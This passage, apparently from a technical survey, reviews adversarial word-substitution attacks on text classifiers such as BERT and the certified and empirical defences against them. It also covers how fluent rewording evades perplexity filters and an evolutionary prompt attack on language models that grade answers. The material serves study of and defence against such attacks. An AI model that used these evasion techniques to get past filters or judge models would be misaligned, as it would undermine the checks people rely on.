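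A bias towards low sensitivity can also cause the opposite error. A model whose output changes little when one word changes may keep the same answer even when an added "not" should reverse it.

### The robustness radius

A text has a robustness radius of r if no combination of r or fewer allowed substitutions makes the classifier wrong. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried to find the largest such r for each text, which they call R. Computing R exactly is too hard in general, so they found upper and lower bounds for it.

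Let R be the largest number of token swaps that a classifier withstands on a given text, whichever swaps are chosen. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on R. If five swaps fool the classifier, R is at most 4. When r is small, it is feasible to test every text within r swaps of the original, and if none fools the classifier, R is at least r. If a complete check of up to three swaps finds no error and an attack succeeds with five, R must be 3 or 4.

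An attack that changes many words gives only a loose upper bound on the number of changes needed to fool a model, so Yang and colleagues wrote a search that tries to change as few words as possible. It keeps the most promising altered texts at each step and looks ahead to decide which position to change next. It fooled BERT on 89.9% of 1,000 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified correctly, changing 4.5 words on average. With the same candidate substitutions, TextFooler succeeded on 71.4% and changed about three times the share of words.

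The lower bounds come from testing every combination of substitutions, with up to five synonyms per word, on samples of about 200 texts. The table gives the percentage of texts on which no combination caused an error.

| Model and dataset | 1 swap | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 87.3 | 74.1 | 61.5 | not run |
| LSTM, IMDB | 84.4 | 68.0 | 54.5 | not run |
| BERT, MR | 80.0 | 60.0 | 43.5 | 32.5 |
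| LSTM, MR | 64.0 | 42.0 | 28.0 | 22.0 |
| BERT, SNLI | 28.6 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| LSTM, SNLI | 43.1 | 23.1 | 17.5 | 15.4 |

These results are exact for the listed synonyms, but they took a lot of computation. IMDB reviews that passed the three-swap test took an average of 1.8 hours each with BERT, so the researchers did not test four swaps. The low figures for SNLI are less surprising given that the attacker changes a sentence of about eight words, where one imperfect synonym can easily change the correct label.

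Yang and colleagues also estimated how robust BERT is to random synonym substitutions. They drew 5,000 random versions of each text, with up to a quarter of the words replaced, and counted how many BERT still labeled correctly. For 90.7% of IMDB reviews, it labeled more than nine in ten versions correctly. But an attack that searches for effective synonyms can fool BERT on about 90% of reviews.

The two findings are compatible because a search only has to find one bad version, and a writer who happens to use different synonyms will rarely write it.

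*Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) measures the radius as a distance between embeddings instead of a number of swaps. In its example, replacing "strange" with "odd" stays within the proven safe distance. The word "timeless" falls between the lower and upper bounds, so the method can't determine whether it is safe.

### Interval bound propagation

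If an attacker may change every word of a long review, there are too many combinations to test. Interval bound propagation avoids this by replacing the possible texts with one box that contains them all. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) applied it to synonym swaps in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. In the same month, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied it to both character and synonym swaps.

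A made-up classifier of two-word reviews shows how it works. Each word has a two-dimensional embedding, and each has one allowed replacement:

- "fine" is at (1.0, 0.4) and "decent" at (0.8, 0.2).
- "film" is at (0.1, 0.3) and "movie" at (0.2, 0.1).

If the first word is at (x₁, y₁) and the second at (x₂, y₂), the score is

s = 2x₁ − y₁ + 2x₂ − y₂ − 1

and a positive score means a favourable review. "Fine film" scores 0.5.

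The method keeps only the range of each coordinate. For the first word, x₁ runs from 0.8 to 1.0 and y₁ from 0.2 to 0.4. For the second, x₂ runs from 0.1 to 0.2 and y₂ from 0.1 to 0.3. The lowest possible score takes the bottom of each range that has a positive weight and the top of each range that has a negative one:

2(0.8) − 0.4 + 2(0.1) − 0.3 − 1 = 0.1

The highest possible score, found the opposite way, is 1.1. Since even the lowest is above zero, no combination of these replacements can make the review unfavourable. For any linear layer with weights a, constant b, and ranges from l to u, the two ends are

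a · (l + u)/2 + b ± |a| · (u − l)/2

The four real texts score between 0.3 and 0.9, so the bounds are too wide. The lower bound was calculated with the first word at (0.8, 0.4), where there is no word. If the classifier subtracted 1.2 at the end instead of 1, every real text would still score at least 0.1, but the lower bound would drop to −0.1 and the proof would fail. A failed certificate therefore doesn't show that an attack exists.

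The bounds get looser with depth because interval arithmetic treats the inputs to each layer as independent. Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1. One unit computes x + y and another computes x − y, so each lies between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds the two, the result is 2x, which also lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4 because it lets both units reach 2 at once, which would require y to be both 1 and −1. The range is twice as wide as it should be after these two layers, and would be 32 times too wide after ten layers of this kind.

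*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds become too loose to use on BERT for this reason. Even on a shallow network, they are nearly useless unless training takes them into account. Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1% of IMDB reviews for a normally trained convolutional network.

They therefore trained networks to keep the bounds tight. The training loss combined the usual error with the upper bound on the worst-case error. The boxes started small and grew to full size during training. The networks also learned to rearrange the word embeddings so that synonyms fit into small boxes. Without that step, the convolutional network reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data.

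The researchers proved that the network classified 74.2% of 1,000 IMDB reviews correctly whatever combination of listed synonyms an attacker chose. The genetic attack reduced its accuracy to 75.0%, so the true share of reviews that it classifies correctly under every allowed substitution must lie between those two numbers. Computing the certificates for all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

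The training lowered accuracy on ordinary text from 89% to 81%. The network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, so the training seems to have stopped it from learning some useful distinctions.

Carrying a linear formula through the network instead of a range also tightens the bounds. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) describes a method that bounds the output by a weighted sum of the word embeddings. It then finds the lowest value of that sum for a limited number of swaps, building up the sum one word at a time. In the two-word example, this gives the exact minimum of 0.3 because it considers real words, not the corners of a box. In a deep network, the formula is only a bound on the output, so the result is still somewhat loose.

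### Certificates from a vote

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies a classifier without access to its internals. It uses a form of randomized smoothing, which replaces the classifier's single answer with the most common label it gives across randomly altered copies of the input. To make each copy, a program replaces every word with a random draw from a set of similar words, which can include the word itself.

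Suppose "film" and "movie" each have a set of 100 words, and 95 words are in both. The overlap is 0.95. If an attacker changes "film" to "movie", 95% of the possible draws at that position stay the same. If the attacker makes three such swaps, 0.95³ = 85.7% of the copies could have come from either text with equal probability, and they get the same labels. Only the other 14.3% can change the vote. In general, if q₁, q₂ and so on are the overlaps for the swapped words, the share of votes for any label moves by at most

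Q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × …

In the worst case, the right label loses Q and its closest rival gains Q. The certificate therefore holds if

share for the right label − share for the runner-up > 2Q

If the vote on the original text is 0.80 to 0.20, the gap is 0.60 and Q must be below 0.30:

| Swaps | Largest movement Q | Worst-case vote | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.657 to 0.343 | yes |
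| 6 | 0.265 | 0.535 to 0.465 | yes |
| 7 | 0.302 | 0.498 to 0.502 | no |
| 8 | 0.337 | 0.463 to 0.537 | no |

Ye and colleagues proved that tightening this bound requires more information about the model than its vote shares. For any failed certificate, some classifier with the same vote shares would reach the worst case.

The true vote shares are unknown because there are far too many possible copies to classify. Ye and colleagues sampled 5,000 copies of each text and subtracted a margin for sampling error, which is 0.046 with two labels. In the example with six swaps, the gap exceeds 2Q by 0.070, which is more than the margin, so the certificate still holds. The guarantee is statistical, with at most a 1% chance of certifying a text that doesn't meet the condition.

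On IMDB, Ye and colleagues certified 81.2% of reviews with a convolutional network and 87.4% with BERT against an attacker who could change every word. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, they certified only 24.9%, compared with 14.0% using interval bounds.

A certificate that fails at seven swaps when the overlap is lower can still hold against an attacker who can change every word of a 200-word review, because many words have an overlap of exactly 1. To build the sets, Ye and colleagues linked each word to its synonyms, then to their synonyms, and so on. If the resulting cluster has fewer than 100 words, every word in it gets the same set. The random draws then erase any difference between those words before the text reaches the classifier, so swapping one for another has no effect.

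That protection has a price, because chains of synonyms soon connect words with different meanings. Jia and colleagues considered giving all linked words one shared embedding, and found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would end up in a single group. It included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Ye and colleagues limited the damage by capping the size of the sets. Their results for the convolutional network on IMDB show the trade-off:

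| Largest set size | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5 | 65.6 |
| 50 | 88.5 | 77.3 |
| 100 | 88.1 | 81.2 |
| 250 | 84.8 | 80.0 |
| 1,000 | 67.5 | 65.1 |

With sets of up to 1,000 words, an attacker could gain almost nothing, but the classifier was wrong about a third of the time without any attack.

The 2022 paper on causal intervention makes the same criticism of SAFER, reporting that it gained some robustness but its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82%. The paper's own smoothing method certified 76.5% of IMDB reviews and 90.6% of Yelp reviews. It presents the IMDB figure as the best of the methods compared, though Ye and colleagues had reported 87.4% two years earlier. The two papers presumably used different settings, and certified accuracies are comparable only if the attacker has the same list of synonyms and may change the same number of words.

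### Growth bounds

A third approach limits how steeply the output can change. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, define a growth bound matrix M. Its entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the slope of output i with respect to input coordinate j, ignoring the sign, anywhere in the input space. If a swap moves coordinate j by δⱼ, then

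change in output i ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

If this is smaller than the margin by which the right label leads, the label can't change.

In the two-word example, the slopes are the weights, so the entries of M are 2, 1, 2 and 1. Changing "fine film" to "decent movie" moves the four coordinates by 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and the bound is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0. This exceeds the starting score of 0.5, so the certificate fails, although interval bounds succeeded. The score actually rises by 0.2, but the growth bound ignores the direction of each movement, which makes it looser than the interval bounds here.

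Bouri and Saoud used the matrix mainly as a training penalty. They added the sum of its entries to the loss, so that the network learned to be less sensitive to changes in its input. They derived formulas for LSTMs, convolutional networks and S4, a model that carries a running summary through the text. They also tested networks built on BERT's embeddings. Their experiments used the IMDB and Yahoo! Answers datasets. Training an LSTM this way took 25 seconds per pass through the IMDB data, compared with nearly five minutes for interval bounds.

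They report 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, but this is the LSTM's accuracy under one particle swarm attack, not the share of reviews for which the inequality proves anything. The PWWS attack cut the same model's accuracy to 76.8%. They also computed the LSTM's matrix only for the last step in each reading direction. The effect of a swap earlier in the text reaches that step through all the steps between, and the matrix doesn't limit how much that effect grows.

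Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extended the method to curvature, meaning how quickly the slopes themselves change. Their smooth growth bound tensor T limits the second derivatives, and the inequality becomes

change in output i ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

For a given network, the new bound is never tighter than the old one, although they describe the result as tighter certified robustness. The first sum is the old bound, which already holds by itself, and the second sum can't be negative. A curvature term would help if the first sum used the actual slopes at the original text instead of their largest possible values. In the two-word example, which has no curvature, that version would give the exact change.

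Penalising curvature might still make a network harder to attack. The new paper reports results for LSTMs and convolutional networks on the same two datasets, including 90.7% "certified" accuracy for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers. This too is accuracy under the particle swarm attack. It exceeds the network's clean accuracy of 63.3% because Bouri and colleagues count only the texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. As a share of all texts, it is about 57% (0.633 × 0.907).

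The paper presents the 90.7% as a gain of 23.4 points over the 67.3% for the growth bound matrix. It takes the 67.3% unchanged from the 2025 paper, which seems to count all texts. If so, the older method did better by about ten points on that measure.

| Method | Model and dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Reported "certified" accuracy (%) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Convolutional network, IMDB | 81 | 74.2 | proof |
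| SAFER | Convolutional network, IMDB | 88.1 | 81.2 | statistical guarantee |
| Growth bound matrix | LSTM, IMDB | 89.6 | 84.3 | one attack |
| Smooth growth bound tensor | Convolutional network, Yahoo! Answers | 63.3 | 90.7 | one attack, texts first classified correctly |

### What certificates leave out

A certificate covers only the substitutions on its list. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison of defences for BERT on IMDB, TextFooler cut the accuracy of a SAFER-protected model from 93.5% to 9.5%, about as low as that of an unprotected BERT, although Ye and colleagues had certified 87.4% of reviews. Both results can be correct if TextFooler used words outside SAFER's synonym list. Differences in how the researchers set up the vote may also have contributed to the gap.

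Adding more words to the synonym list isn't a simple remedy, because many listed "synonyms" change the meaning. If a list allows "bad" in place of "good", a certificate proves that swapping them doesn't change the classifier's prediction, which means the classifier is under-sensitive. Most of these certificates also don't cover inserted words, deleted words or reworded sentences.

A certificate also doesn't prove that an answer is right. In an experiment, researchers know the correct labels and count only correct answers as certified. For a new review, the same calculation shows only that the listed swaps can't change the model's label, which may already be wrong.

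Most of the results concern small classifiers, and the largest model covered is BERT. Interval bounds don't work well for current language models, both because the models are deep and because, as Ye and colleagues point out, the existing versions start from whole-word embeddings and don't apply to models that use pieces of words.

A vote needs only the model's answers, so in principle it could certify a commercial language model used as a classifier. The number of copies depends on how clear the vote is. By Ye and colleagues' formula, a vote of 0.95 to 0.05 that swaps can move by at most 0.10 needs about 22 copies, while the example with six swaps needs about 2,150. A harder requirement is that the model must still classify texts after a program has randomly replaced many of their words. Ye and colleagues trained their classifiers on such texts, but a customer of a commercial model may be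 unable to do so.

For generated text, one must also decide what the certificate should guarantee. Requiring the same answer word for word is too strict, since two differently worded answers can both be right. Such a guarantee is also hard to prove, because one changed token can alter the rest of the answer. In 2019, Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could be useful for tasks such as translation.

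A vote could instead certify one yes-or-no property of the answer, such as whether it gives the correct dose of a drug. The researcher would check that property in the answers to many randomly altered questions and apply the same inequality. The guarantee would cover only the dose, and it would be no more reliable than the program that checks the dose.

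## Experiments with training and filtering defences

Most defences have no proof that they work, so researchers test them by experiment. They either train the model on altered texts or screen each text before the model classifies it, then attack the defended model to measure how much accuracy remains. A good score can be misleading because the defence may stop only the attack that its designers trained against, fail once the attacker knows how it works, or reduce accuracy on ordinary text too much.

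The best-known experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and test defences for small classifiers such as BERT, so their results are mostly of historical interest. The few tests on large language models are more recent.

### Training against the worst swap

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to lower the average loss on the training texts. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst allowed version of each text:

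min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} loss(f_θ(x′), y) ]

The maximum represents an attacker looking for the most damaging substitution, and the minimum represents a trainer changing the weights to reduce that damage.

Take a favourable review, "a fine film", in which the attacker may change "fine" to "decent" and "film" to "movie". Suppose the model currently gives the label "favourable" these probabilities:

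- "a fine film": 90%, a loss of 0.11
- "a fine movie": 85%, a loss of 0.16
- "a decent film": 70%, a loss of 0.36
- "a decent movie": 40%, a loss of 0.92

The search picks "a decent movie". The trainer calculates how the loss on that text depends on each weight, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the probability of the correct label rises to 55%, the model gets this version right. The search starts again at the next step because the new weights may have made another version the worst.

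A trainer can check four substituted versions of a text, but a 215-word review has too many to check. Training then has to rely on a search, and it corrects only the errors that the search finds. Certified training avoids this limitation by lowering an upper bound on the worst loss across all versions.

### A2T: a cheaper attack to train on

Repeatedly searching thousands of training texts is slow. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) reduce the time needed with a word-swap attack called A2T. TextFooler ranks words by importance by running the model once per word, while A2T ranks them with a single gradient calculation and checks sentence similarity with a smaller model. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 100 minutes with A2T and 288 with TextFooler.

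In one experiment, researchers trained BERT for one pass on the original texts. Before each of three more passes, they shuffled the training set and attacked the model on it until the number of altered texts that fooled the model reached 20% of the set's size. They then trained BERT on both the original and altered texts, weighting the two losses equally. On IMDB, 20% worked better than larger shares.

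The table gives attack success rates against BERT after normal training and after A2T training, with clean accuracy in the last row.

| Attack | IMDB (%) | MR (%) | Yelp (%) | SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T itself | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
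| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| Particle swarm | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |
| *Clean accuracy* | 94.0 → 94.5 | 85.4 → 85.6 | 96.3 → 96.7 | 90.3 → 90.2 |

On IMDB, these rates imply that accuracy rose from about 54% to 82% under A2T's own attack and from about 14% to 32% under TextFooler. The training barely reduced accuracy on clean text.

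Yoo and Qi conclude that A2T training also defends against other word-swap attacks. The IMDB results support this, but on the short texts of MR and SNLI, TextFooler and PWWS still succeeded at least 80% of the time. A2T's filters are strict, so the model may have trained on milder changes than those in the later attacks. Some of the remaining successes also should not count as model errors, since people reject many of TextFooler's swaps.

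A defence can withstand nearly all of a stored set of attacks and still fail against most new attacks aimed directly at it. Yoo and Qi collected TextFooler's altered IMDB reviews that had fooled the normally trained BERT, and the A2T-trained BERT classified 94% of them correctly. But when TextFooler searched for new alterations against the A2T-trained model, it succeeded on 66% of the reviews.

They also trained models on an A2T variant that takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions. Clean accuracy fell in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by up to three points. They suspect that BERT's suggestions often change the meaning, which would mean the models were trained on wrongly labelled texts.

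### ASCC: training on averages of words

The worst swap is hard to find partly because there is nothing between one word and the next for a gradient to follow. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, filled in the gaps. During training with their method, ASCC, the attacker may replace a word's embedding with any weighted average of the embeddings of its substitutes:

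v = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ, where every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

The possible averages form the convex hull of the substitutes, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In the earlier two-word example, "fine" was at (1.0, 0.4) and "decent" at (0.8, 0.2). Interval bounds had to cover the whole box between them, including the corner (0.8, 0.4), where there is no word. The convex hull is only the straight line segment between the two words.

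Most points on the line between two words aren't words themselves. Dong and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the entropy of the weights, −Σ wⱼ log wⱼ. The entropy is 0.69 halfway between two words and 0 when one word has all the weight, so the search tends to end near a real word. Under the PWWS attack, a convolutional network on IMDB kept 75.7% accuracy with the penalty and 61.6% without it.

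| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Under the genetic attack (%) | Under PWWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDB | 88.5 → 82.5 | 1.0 → 79.0 | 0.2 → 77.1 |
| Convolutional network, IMDB | 87.2 → 81.7 | 7.0 → 78.2 | 11.3 → 76.2 |
| BERT, IMDB | 92.2 → 77.5 | 16.4 → 70.2 | not given |
| Sum of word embeddings, SNLI | 80.1 → 77.2 | 28.8 → 76.3 | 15.4 → 75.1 |

These gains are much larger than A2T's, but accuracy on clean text falls further. BERT's error rate on ordinary reviews nearly tripled, from 7.8% to 22.5%. Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on the share of reviews an attacker alters, p. Overall accuracy is 92.2 − 75.8p with normal training and 77.5 − 7.3p with ASCC. The two are equal at p = 0.21, so ASCC makes BERT more accurate overall only if the attacker alters more than about a fifth of the reviews.

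The test was also easier than A2T's, because the genetic attack and PWWS both drew on the synonym list that the training had covered. The two attacks search in different ways, so the results show that the models withstand a new search method, but not how they would do against substitutes outside that list.

Much of the protection seems to come from the embeddings. Dong and colleagues froze the embeddings from an ASCC-trained model and trained an LSTM on them normally. It kept 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with standard embeddings, probably because ASCC had moved synonyms closer together, so swapping them changed the model's input little.

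### SP-Defense and the measure ρ

Attack success rates record whether an attacker found at least one way to fool the model on a text, and ignore how many ways there were. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, count them for attacks that replace a single word. For each word w in the vocabulary V, let κ(w) be the share of correctly classified texts whose label flips when w replaces one of their words, at whichever position works. Then

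ρ = 1 − (average of κ(w) over all words in V)

Suppose there are four texts and five vocabulary words, which makes 20 pairs. If "online" flips two of the texts, another word flips one, and the other three words flip none, ρ is 17/20, or 85%.

Calculating ρ exactly for BERT on AG News took 197 hours on a graphics processor and gave 90.9%, so an average word could change the classification of about 9% of the articles. The most powerful 0.1% of words could change the classification of as many as 38.7%. Inserting "online", for instance, repeatedly made the classifier label business stories as technology stories.

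SP-Defense trains the classifier further on texts with one word changed, keeping the original label. For half of each training batch, it uses the gradient to estimate which swap would be most damaging and makes that swap. The other half mixes unaltered texts, texts with a random swap, and texts with one word replaced by one that is much more common under a different label.

Xu and colleagues tested it on four datasets of news, film reviews and hate speech. It raised ρ by an average of 14.6 percentage points for BERT and 13.9 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points. The researchers also ran three other attacks, including TextFooler, which can change several words. The success rate of these attacks fell in 20 of 24 comparisons.

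The averages for ρ look better than they would on new texts, because Xu and colleagues measured them on training texts, which the model had already seen with many swapped words. On test texts, the gains were 8.7 and 8.4 points. On MR, BERT's ρ was 99.8% for training texts and 83.1% for test texts.

A high ρ isn't always desirable, either, because the measure counts every flipped label as a failure, even if the new word reverses the meaning. A classifier should change its label when "terrible" replaces "good" in a one-line review, so a perfect classifier would score below 100%. SP-Defense may even train classifiers to keep the label in such cases, since it can put a word typical of unfavourable reviews into a favourable one without changing the label.

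The researchers' own single-word attack, SP-Attack, provides better evidence. It rejects texts that are too different from the original, and people judged that 87% of its altered news items and 93% of its altered film reviews kept their label. SP-Defense lowered the attack's success rate against BERT from 82.7% to 33.7% on AG News and from 93.5% to 61.8% on MR, so changing one word could still fool the defended model on most film reviews.

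### Detecting rare words and rewriting them

Filtering leaves the classifier as it is and tries to catch altered texts on the way in. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, by Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, uses the fact that attacks tend to replace words with rarer ones. The filter works in three steps:

1. It replaces each rare word with its most common synonym or near neighbour.
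2. It runs the classifier on both versions.
3. It flags the text if the probability of the original prediction falls by more than a set amount.

In one example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, classified the altered review as negative with 56.3% confidence. After the filter changed the two rare words back to "smart" and "sweet", RoBERTa classified the review as positive with 99.9% confidence. Its confidence in "negative" had fallen from 56.3% to about 0.1%, which is a clear sign of tampering.

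| Attack on RoBERTa | Detected (%) | False alarms (%) | Accuracy under attack, before → after rewriting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic, IMDB | 81.5 | 9.3 | 47.7 → 80.6 |
| PWWS, IMDB | 76.4 | 9.3 | 41.0 → 75.4 |
| Genetic, SST-2 | 57.0 | 11.4 | 40.8 → 61.7 |
| PWWS, SST-2 | 65.6 | 11.4 | 57.4 → 78.2 |

With a false-alarm rate of 9.3%, most of the filter's alarms would be false when attacks are uncommon. Suppose someone has attacked 100 of 10,000 reviews with PWWS. The filter would catch about 76 of them and also flag about 920 unaltered reviews, so 92% of its alarms would be false. Mozes and colleagues could set a stricter limit on false alarms, but at rates of 1% to 5% the filter missed up to two thirds of the altered texts from some attacks.

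Rewriting every text and classifying the new version avoids the alarms. This restored much of the lost accuracy, and on unaltered reviews it lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2. DISP, a competing method, trains one BERT model to find suspicious words and another to replace them. DISP restored less accuracy in all eight comparisons. In the romantic comedy example, it kept "odoriferous" and replaced "impertinent" with "little".

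An attacker who knows about the frequency filter can choose substitutes that are as common as the original words. The filter would probably leave these unchanged. Mozes and colleagues tested this restriction and found that it left fewer candidate substitutes and made the attacks much weaker. They did not determine whether the filter would catch the attacks that still worked.

### Why fluent rewording gets past a perplexity filter

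A perplexity filter rejects any text that a reference language model predicts too poorly. Clumsy swaps raise perplexity, but they raise it less in longer texts because perplexity is based on an average over all the tokens. Suppose a text has an average negative log-likelihood of 3.9, and an attacker makes three swaps that each add 5 to one token's negative log-likelihood. In a text of 20 tokens, the average rises by 0.75 and perplexity roughly doubles, from 49 to 105. In a text of 200 tokens, the average rises by only 0.075 and perplexity goes from 49 to 53, which is well within the normal variation between texts.

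Rewording the whole sentence removes even that signal, because a person or a language model can choose words that suit each other, which makes every token about as predictable as in any other text. A threshold low enough to reject such a sentence would also reject many ordinary ones, especially those with technical terms, unusual names or poor spelling. An attacker who knows about the filter can also discard high-perplexity candidates during the search, as many attacks already do.

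### A 2026 test on language models that act as judges

In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) tested a perplexity filter and other defences on language models that grade answers. The attack, called ASA, keeps a population of 50 prompts and improves them over 20 generations, using about 1,000 queries. It swaps synonyms, rewords passages and inserts distracting text. It rewards prompts mainly for changing the grading model's verdict and partly for staying similar to the original. An attack succeeds if the score moves by at least two points or the preferred answer changes.

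The attack is mainly a form of prompt injection, so the results are only indirect evidence about token substitution. But it combines swaps with fluent rewording, which should be the hardest combination for a perplexity filter to detect. Without a defence, ASA succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and 45.7% against GPT-4.

| Defence | Success rate of ASA (%) |
|---|---|
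| None (Gemma-3-4B) | 73.8 |
| Perplexity filter | 58.4 |
| Filter for injected instructions | 63.7 |
| Content moderation | 67.5 |
| All three filters | 42.1 |
| Vote of 3 models | 39.4 |
| Vote of 5 models | 26.8 |
| Vote of 7 models | 19.3 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about six or seven percentage points. The perplexity filter cut the attack's success rate by about a fifth. Even the modest gains are hard to judge because Maloyan gives no false-alarm rates for the filters, and a filter could stop every attack by rejecting every text.

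Voting worked much better, but it only helps if the models usually resist the attack. If an attack fools each of seven models 35% of the time, independently, it fools the majority 20% of the time, close to the measured 19.3%. At 55%, it fools the majority 61% of the time, which is worse than using a single model. Attacks transferred between the open models at rates of 50.5% to 62.6%, so the committee probably worked because it had members that resisted better than that.

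Maloyan suggests that voting helps because an attack tailored to one model transfers only partly to models with a different design. An attacker who knew about the vote could run the search against the majority verdict, which might weaken the defence. Voting with seven models needs about seven times the computation. Maloyan puts the loss in ordinary performance at about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

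The judges in these tests were older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The thesis includes no new experiments with adversarial training. The strongest recent results for training defences on language models involve varied tokenizations rather than swapped words.

### When a model learns to ignore too much

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the original answer when it sees an altered text. This is right only if the substitution preserves that answer. In a sentence pair from Chen and colleagues, the first sentence, that employers are still driving, supports the second, that employers have continued to operate motor vehicles.

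"Employers" and "employees" occur in similar contexts, so a list of neighbouring words may offer one as a substitute for the other. If the trainer makes that swap in the second sentence of a pair and keeps the label "supports", the model learns to ignore the difference between them. It will be harder to fool with synonyms, but it will also accept claims about the wrong people. BERT was already prone to this error. When Chen and colleagues replaced "Employers" with "employee" in the second sentence, it still answered "supports" with 99.5% confidence.

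They measured how training affects both errors on MNLI, which has sentence pairs like SNLI's but from more varied sources, and on pairs of questions from the website Quora. One attack replaced words with synonyms to make the model change its answer. The other replaced one word with its antonym and succeeded if the model kept its answer. Each cell shows the success rate of the synonym attack, followed by that of the antonym attack.

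| Training | MNLI, BERT (%) | MNLI, RoBERTa (%) | Quora, BERT (%) | Quora, RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6 / 57.5 | 30.9 / 55.9 | 21.2 / 44.9 | 18.9 / 40.5 |
| A2T | 21.7 / 56.5 | 19.8 / 56.8 | 14.7 / 36.3 | 13.0 / 42.4 |
| SAFER | 10.6 / 63.3 | 10.0 / 67.2 | 4.8 / 50.1 | 4.9 / 46.1 |
| Balanced | 25.7 / 34.3 | 27.5 / 33.0 | 15.7 / 16.2 | 16.9 / 13.0 |

SAFER's training, which randomly replaces words with similar ones, gave the best protection against synonym substitutions but increased antonym errors in all four cases. Accuracy on ordinary text was always within 1.6 points of that achieved with normal training, so a test on such text would not have revealed the increase.

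Chen and colleagues' results don't support their claim that A2T also makes models more vulnerable to antonyms. The antonym attack's success rate fell in both tests on BERT and rose by only one or two points in both tests on RoBERTa. The difference between A2T and SAFER may come from their word lists. For SAFER, Chen and colleagues took neighbours from standard embeddings, which often place antonyms close together, so some of the training texts may have contained an antonym with the label unchanged. A2T uses embeddings adjusted to keep antonyms apart. If that is the reason, poor synonym lists cause part of the trade-off, and better lists would reduce it.

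Their own method, balanced adversarial training, teaches the model both lessons at once. For each text x, it makes one version with synonyms and one with an antonym, and compares the model's internal representations of the three. The version in the table adds this term to the usual loss:

max(0, d(x, synonym version) + m − d(x, antonym version))

Here d is the distance between two representations and m is a margin. With a margin of 1, and distances from the original text of 0.1 for the synonym version and 0.3 for the antonym version, the penalty is 0.8. If training increases the antonym distance to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.2. The model therefore learns to treat the synonym version as nearly the same text as the original and the antonym version as a different text.

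Balanced training cut antonym errors by about 40% on MNLI and by almost two thirds or more on the Quora questions, and it hardly reduced clean accuracy. However, it protected less well against synonym attacks. On MNLI with BERT, the synonym attack succeeded 25.7% of the time after balanced training, compared with 10.6% after SAFER's training.

The training and test antonyms both came from WordNet, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model became more careful about meaning in general or only about this type of change. Negation would be a natural further test, because adding "not" changes the meaning without using an antonym. Chen and colleagues tried it on the SAFER-trained models and found that models more resistant to synonym substitutions also missed more negations on the Quora questions, but the pattern was not clear on MNLI.

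## Reports from spam filters, moderation and other systems in use

Spammers were changing words to get past automatic filters in the early 2000s, long before anyone attacked BERT, and social media users do it now. Most reports show what people tried but not whether it worked, because telling whether it worked requires knowing what the filter would have done with the original wording.

### Spam filters

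The simplest filters looked for forbidden words. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* reports a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile. He described messages whose senders had altered these words so that a person could still read them but a basic word filter might miss them.

Statistical filters were harder to fool. A naive Bayes filter learns how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then adds up the evidence from all the words in a message:

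log-odds of spam = starting value + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

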